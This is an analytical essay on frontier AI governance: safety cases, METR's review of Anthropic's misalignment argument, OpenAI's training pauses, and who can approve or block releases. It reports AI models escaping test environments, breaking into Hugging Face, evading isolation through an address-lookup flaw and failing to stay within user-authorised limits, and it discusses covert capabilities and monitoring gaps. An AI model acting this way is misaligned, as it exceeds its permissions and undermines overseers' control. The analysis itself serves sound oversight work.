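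Some developers write separate documents for these legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* overlaps with its Preparedness Framework, but the two may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the Frontier Governance Framework depends on how much computation was used to train a model. Calvin says Anthropic's equivalent contains no binding provisions on internal use. If so, Anthropic would need something else to satisfy the European code, which covers development and use as well as release. A model could be acceptable under one document and not the other, so anyone assessing a decision to go ahead needs to know which one the company applied.

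### Anthropic's argument and METR's review

Anthropic's August 2026 report contains one of the most detailed public arguments of this kind. It covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. In February the rating was "very low", according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026). The argument rests on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to do serious harm unnoticed, and that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all its behaviour without Anthropic knowing. Other claims are that precautions would probably limit the damage from several kinds of misalignment.

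METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that they agreed with it, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

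An invented calculation shows why the reason for agreeing matters. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if a model is able to do great harm covertly, the model is severely misaligned, and the safeguards fail.

| | Chance that the model is capable enough | Chance that it is severely misaligned | Chance that the safeguards fail | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer, current model | 0.1% | 2% | 50% | 1 in 100,000 |
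| Sceptical reviewer, current model | 0.1% | 50% | 100% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Developer, next model | 20% | 2% | 50% | 1 in 500 |
| Sceptical reviewer, next model | 20% | 50% | 100% | 1 in 10 |

The developer and the reviewer might both call the current risk low but disagree about the next model, because the reviewer's confidence came from a weakness that the developer is working to remove. METR's agreement therefore applies to the models of July 2026 and gives little support to a low risk rating for stronger models. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that capabilities change suddenly with scale.

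The review also judges a conclusion separately from the argument for it, so a safety case with a correct conclusion still fails if its support is inadequate. METR (2026) had drawn this distinction in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR had much more access to private data when it reviewed the August report's section on the same subject, and agreed that the risk was low.

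Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers' criticisms are probably more informative than their agreement, since a reviewer with limited access can find a gap in an argument but can't easily confirm that the models are safe.

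### OpenAI's pauses and its safety cases

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Later that month it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. (Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.) Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the largest planned training run remained on hold after the two-week pause, while OpenAI gathered more evidence from smaller runs.

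OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays". The monitoring alone added an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI was therefore willing to accept substantial expense and delay for safety, and the Critical threshold had some effect before release, as the framework intended. But showing that the monitoring was proportionate would also require an estimate of how much risk it removed and what the other options would have achieved.

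The precautions did not prevent another incident. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, a research model in training got around its isolation on 20 September by using a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. The model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. An escape prompted this halt, so a framework that makes developers act only when a model crosses a capability threshold would be incomplete. It should also specify which incidents require the company to stop and what must change before it resumes.

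OpenAI published its guidelines for training safety cases during the halt. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three groups of measures. Developers would avoid rewarding models for cheating, contain them in secure test environments, and monitor them with records that nobody can alter.

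OpenAI's guidelines answer part of a complaint by Feakins and colleagues. They say many safety cases for frontier AI argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. OpenAI's guidelines start the safety argument earlier, during training. They do not cover internal use or release, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

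By then OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access and using its strongest models to look for ways out. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. These precautions are substantial, and OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow releases. Whether they are enough depends on how much protection OpenAI considers sufficient for each model's capabilities and access, and a safety case has to justify that judgement.

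A reviewer might test such a case by examining one of the new controls, OpenAI's ability to stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Under the targets OpenAI set in August, an alert could take up to 30 minutes to reach staff, who then had up to 30 more to decide whether it was a false alarm. A dangerous model could therefore run for about an hour before the order to halt. If OpenAI has not tightened those targets since, faster alerts would reduce the risk far more than a faster switch, and OpenAI should explain in its safety case why it has not required them.

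## Who makes the decision and who can overrule it

OpenAI chose the time limits for stopping a dangerous model and also decides whether they are short enough. In older industries, different organisations usually set the standard, write the safety case, check it and grant permission. Someone who thinks the decision is wrong can then take it to a body that did not help make it.

### Six roles in four fields

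The table compares a British nuclear plant, software that reads medical scans in the EU, a driverless car under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, and a frontier AI model.

| Role | Nuclear plant | Medical software | Driverless car | Frontier AI model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sets the standard | Parliament, HSE and ONR | EU lawmakers, though the manufacturer chooses its risk criteria | Parliament and the transport department | Mostly the developer, within the European code for those who sign it |
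| Writes the safety case or its equivalent | Operator | Manufacturer | Company that wants authorisation | Developer |
| Signs it | Operator's senior managers | Manufacturer | The same company | Developer's executives |
| Assesses it independently | Operator's internal assessors, then ONR | Notified body | Vehicle approval agency | Evaluators the developer invites |
| Grants permission | ONR, alongside environmental and planning authorities | Notified body, by issuing a certificate | Transport secretary | Developer |
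| May challenge the result | Objectors, at the planning stage or in court | National authorities and injured patients | Anyone affected, in court | European Commission, US states and private plaintiffs |

A nuclear operator's managers sign the safety case and remain responsible for the plant, but they cannot start a reactor without ONR's permission. ONR sets numerical targets, assesses the safety case against them and decides whether the operator may proceed, so an operator who thinks a target is too strict has to argue with the organisation that wrote it. The British transport department has similar roles for driverless cars. It writes the safety principles, one of its agencies approves the vehicle, and its minister authorises it.

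A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved to assess medical devices. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees, so a strict notified body may lose customers to a lenient one.

A frontier AI developer holds almost every role in decisions about its own systems' safety. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with American aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. But giving that one role to a regulator is not enough. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX, and investigators later found the checks had missed faulty assumptions about its flight-control software. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

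Dividing the work among too many organisations causes a different problem. Fingleton found that a British nuclear project may face several regulators, as many as eight in defence, with none in charge. If each of the eight had a 5 percent chance of objecting to a sound design, the chance of at least one objection would be 34 percent. But if each also had a 30 percent chance of noticing a real flaw, the chance that at least one would notice it would be 94 percent. Both figures are probably too high because regulators often share data and assumptions, but extra checks still cause delay and find mistakes.

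Fingleton proposes a Commission on Nuclear Regulation, which would hear from regulators, industry and others, in public where national security allows, and then make the final decision. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), the government did not immediately adopt it and is moving towards a lead regulator instead. The same article defends the way bodies with separate duties for safety, the environment and planning now scrutinise one another. A lead regulator that coordinates the others but leaves them free to object would keep more of that scrutiny than a single arbiter would.

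Fingleton also wants safety cases to be documents that duty holders use, not a paper exercise to get regulators' approval. Very few people at the Nimrod aircraft's base knew that its safety case existed, which supports his point. But an operator would still need to give the regulator a complete argument, and engineers writing only for colleagues may leave out what an outsider needs.

### Who has the best claim to decide

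The duty holder usually knows the system best, but it gains from approval and may not pay for all the harm if something goes wrong. Suppose approval is worth £20 million to a company, and the system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that does £50 billion of harm. The expected harm is £50 million, so society loses on average. But if the company could pay only £1 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss would be £1 million, so going ahead would look very profitable.

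Compulsory insurance can reduce this problem, because an insurer that must pay for the harm will want to check the risk. But it may not work for frontier AI. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that Anthropic told investors in November the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

A regulator does not profit from approval, but the public is more likely to blame it for an accident than for a delay. If approving a driverless fleet a year early would prevent 20 deaths but carry a 1 in 20 chance of a fault that kills 30 people, approval would save 18.5 lives on average. But the official who approved it would face an inquiry and 30 bereaved families if the fault occurred, whereas nobody could identify the 20 people who died because the official waited. Fingleton blames extreme risk aversion for part of the delay and cost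 in the nuclear sector. Requiring regulators to publish an estimate of the harm from delay would give them some reason to avoid delay.

The best argument for Fingleton's proposal that ministers should define tolerable nuclear risk is that elected governments can claim a mandate to choose between safety, cheaper energy and other public goals. But ministers who have promised new power stations also want them built. 39 Essex Chambers point out that regulators such as ONR operate at arm's length from ministers to protect safety decisions from political and economic pressure. Objectors can ask a court to review a decision that seems to put speed ahead of a legal duty, but judges have traditionally deferred to regulators on highly technical questions.

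It seems best for ministers to set general limits before a company applies, and for an independent regulator to decide whether the application meets them. A minister who has announced a particular plant cannot easily judge its safety case impartially.

A government may also leave the decision to companies. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that each company agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to make sure problems are fixed. Trump called for "tremendous self-regulation". The accord separates some of the roles inside each company, but it has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

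The people exposed to a risk have the most at stake, and they may know things that engineers don't, such as which crossing children use on the way to school. Their consent also has moral weight. But people near a proposed site may refuse a project that would benefit millions of others, who may be just as willing to impose it on them.

### When the public took part

In 2017, South Korea gave a citizens' panel influence over whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in, who had promised in his campaign to scrap them, halted construction and agreed to respect the panel's conclusion. The organisers surveyed about 20,000 people and used the results to choose a panel with a similar mix of ages, regions and opinions. The members studied arguments from both sides for about a month and then met for three days.

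In the first survey, about 37 percent wanted to finish the two half-built reactors, 28 percent wanted to stop, and the rest were undecided. By the end, 59.5 percent of the 471 panel members wanted to finish them. The panel changed the outcome, and construction resumed. Its members treated the reactors separately from long-term policy, since a majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future. But because the panel represented the whole country, few of its members lived near the reactors.

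Finland gives local people more power, because a municipality can refuse to host a nuclear facility. In 2000 the council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 to accept an underground repository for spent nuclear fuel. Eurajoki already had two reactors, which provided jobs and tax revenue, so its residents knew the industry and had reasons to support it. The vote is good evidence that people can accept a risk when they are free to refuse it, but a town without that history might have voted differently.

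England's search for a similar site depended on which levels of local government had to agree. In January 2013, two district councils in west Cumbria voted to continue the search, but Cumbria County Council voted against, which ended it there. The government then removed this veto for future sites by changing its policy so that no single level of local government could block one.

These are individual cases, and the places and governments that try public participation are not typical. In 2008, a US National Research Council panel reviewed a much larger body of research and concluded that participation generally improves the quality and legitimacy of environmental decisions when officials do it well, and that doing it badly can make matters worse. One common failure is to consult people after making the important choices, when the public can influence only the details.

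AI companies have asked the public narrower questions. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. The participants helped decide how the model should behave, but not whether Anthropic should build or release a more powerful one.

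### Who can stop a release inside an AI company

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The committee can also delay a release until the model meets safety criteria, according to *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, a Dutch report by Tweakers on a 2024 announcement.

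In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that the advisory group "may" review its decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient. If that review is optional, whoever decides when to ask for it has considerable power. Ziosi and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies may have few internal rules for deciding when staff can start using a new model. Requiring a safety review at this stage, as OpenAI does, is therefore an improvement, even though the company runs the review itself.

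European law adds another board. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes the directors of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk in the EU. OpenAI does not say in the framework whether those directors could refuse a model that the American leadership had approved. Their oversight would be an independent check only if they had that power and enough information to use it.

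In September, OpenAI declined to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits users had authorised. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, on the "trade off" between staying within those limits and avoiding laziness when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI set the standard and decided how to balance caution against usefulness. In KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*, Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute welcomes the decision but says independent, government-approved regulators should also verify safety.

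Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to appoint some of its directors. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the trust and the board must also both approve when Anthropic goes ahead partly because a model's marginal risk is small. This extra check matters here because small marginal risks can add up.

Anthropic strengthened the trust's position in April (Anthropic, 2026). The trust can now request an outside review of a risk report, must approve the choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings. Anthropic also clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. But this does not oblige it to pause, and the trust's right to request a review is weaker than a general right to stop a release.

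Google DeepMind's own governance body judges its safety cases, so all three developers can overrule their safety staff without asking anyone outside the company.

### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for frontier models, though it does not license them before release. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce the model's risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

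A fine of 3 percent of annual sales equals about 11 days of sales. A company that expected to gain months of advantage over its rivals might accept that, so the power to restrict a model is probably more important than the power to fine.

The Commission's first major use of these powers concerns the AI agents that escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, on the advice of its scientific panel, the Commission asked both companies in October about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The Commission received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

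Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials had requested information and were assessing the replies.

The companies may argue that the law exempts research on models they have not yet put on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market. On that interpretation, the Commission could act against a developer after a model escaped but might have no authority over weak containment beforehand.

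The people who spoke to Bloomberg also described a broader argument that the escapes could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act gives this argument some support because it requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks from development as well as use. The broader reading would make the Commission a much more useful check, since an uncontrolled model may be most dangerous before its release.

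### The lawsuit to freeze frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* names the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. According to Athrappully, they want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best.

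The plaintiffs are suing under a California law against unfair business practices. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computers, citing recent hacking incidents and warnings from the companies' own leaders. To sue under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in a 2023 case involving a medical association.

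The case is worth taking seriously partly because no American authority has to approve a frontier model in advance. If the companies' leaders are right about the danger, suing only after a disaster would be pointless. The plaintiffs also object in their complaint that no other industry may "self-regulate the development of such dangerous products".

The proposed order, however, is a crude way to control the risk. It would prevent a company from replacing its current model with a more capable but much better controlled one. It would also freeze each company at its present level, so the leader could keep offering a model that its rivals were forbidden to match. It would not bind developers outside the case, including those in China. The judge would need to consider how much danger would remain if these five companies stopped and others continued, and what medical and scientific benefits people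 would lose.

The case is at an early stage, and by early December there was no sign of a ruling. The day after the filing, Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* explained that nothing had changed for users because the plaintiffs are trying to prevent new models, not shut down existing products.

State governments have asked for narrower orders. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the request was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI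 in November, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

Florida's request seems the easiest for a court to handle, because a judge could leave the technical assessment to a qualified overseer. The nonprofits' order would require the court itself to decide which models count as more capable, and the eight states' order would require it to decide when a model is aligned.

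Congress could also change who has the power to intervene. According to thezvi, a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would replace parts of state law with federal rules. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the draft, says it seems to set "an enormously high bar" for the federal government to block a model. If he is right, the bill could weaken the states' power to stop a dangerous model without giving the federal government a practical way to stop one.

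### What a challenger needs to see

To contest a decision, a critic needs to know what risk the developer considered acceptable, how much risk it thinks remains, which precautions it rejected and why, and who approved the decision. A developer can usually disclose these things without helping an attacker. Suppose its monitoring misses 30 of 100 staged attempts to steal a model. Publishing that failure rate lets critics judge whether the monitoring is good enough. But details of the methods that escaped detection could help a thief, so the developer has good reason to show them only to trusted reviewers.

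Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information about its safety work. Malicious people could use some of it, and other parts, such as details of computing and training, are commercially sensitive. The second reason is harder to assess because commercial secrets are often evidence about safety. For example, if a company trained a model in a way that rewarded it for deceiving its supervisors, the training method would be both a commercial secret and evidence about the model's safety.

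Outside evaluators can see information that a company will not publish. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the complete version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. Readers still could not see the missing passages, but METR could tell them whether the redactions were reasonable.

Much depends on what evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that, as of 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control after their chief executives publicly supported independent assessment. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

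Ten days later, Anthropic announced better terms for METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question them. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need its approval to publish.

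OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee's warning could therefore stay private if no document supported it, although Apollo could report that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

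These terms let evaluators inform the public but not stop a release. The companies also choose their evaluators, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. One solution would be for a regulator to choose the evaluator and the developer to pay. The approval role of Anthropic's trust partly addresses this problem, because the executives whose work is under review no longer make the final choice.

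Companies can challenge laws that require disclosure. SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, is suing California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports that the company argues the information is valuable only because it is secret. The company also claims that the law violates its right to free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry an appeal court ruling on this claim could undo other transparency laws, even if the company loses its own case. If that happened, critics of a frontier model would have to rely more on what its developer chose to publish and on the evaluators it had invited.
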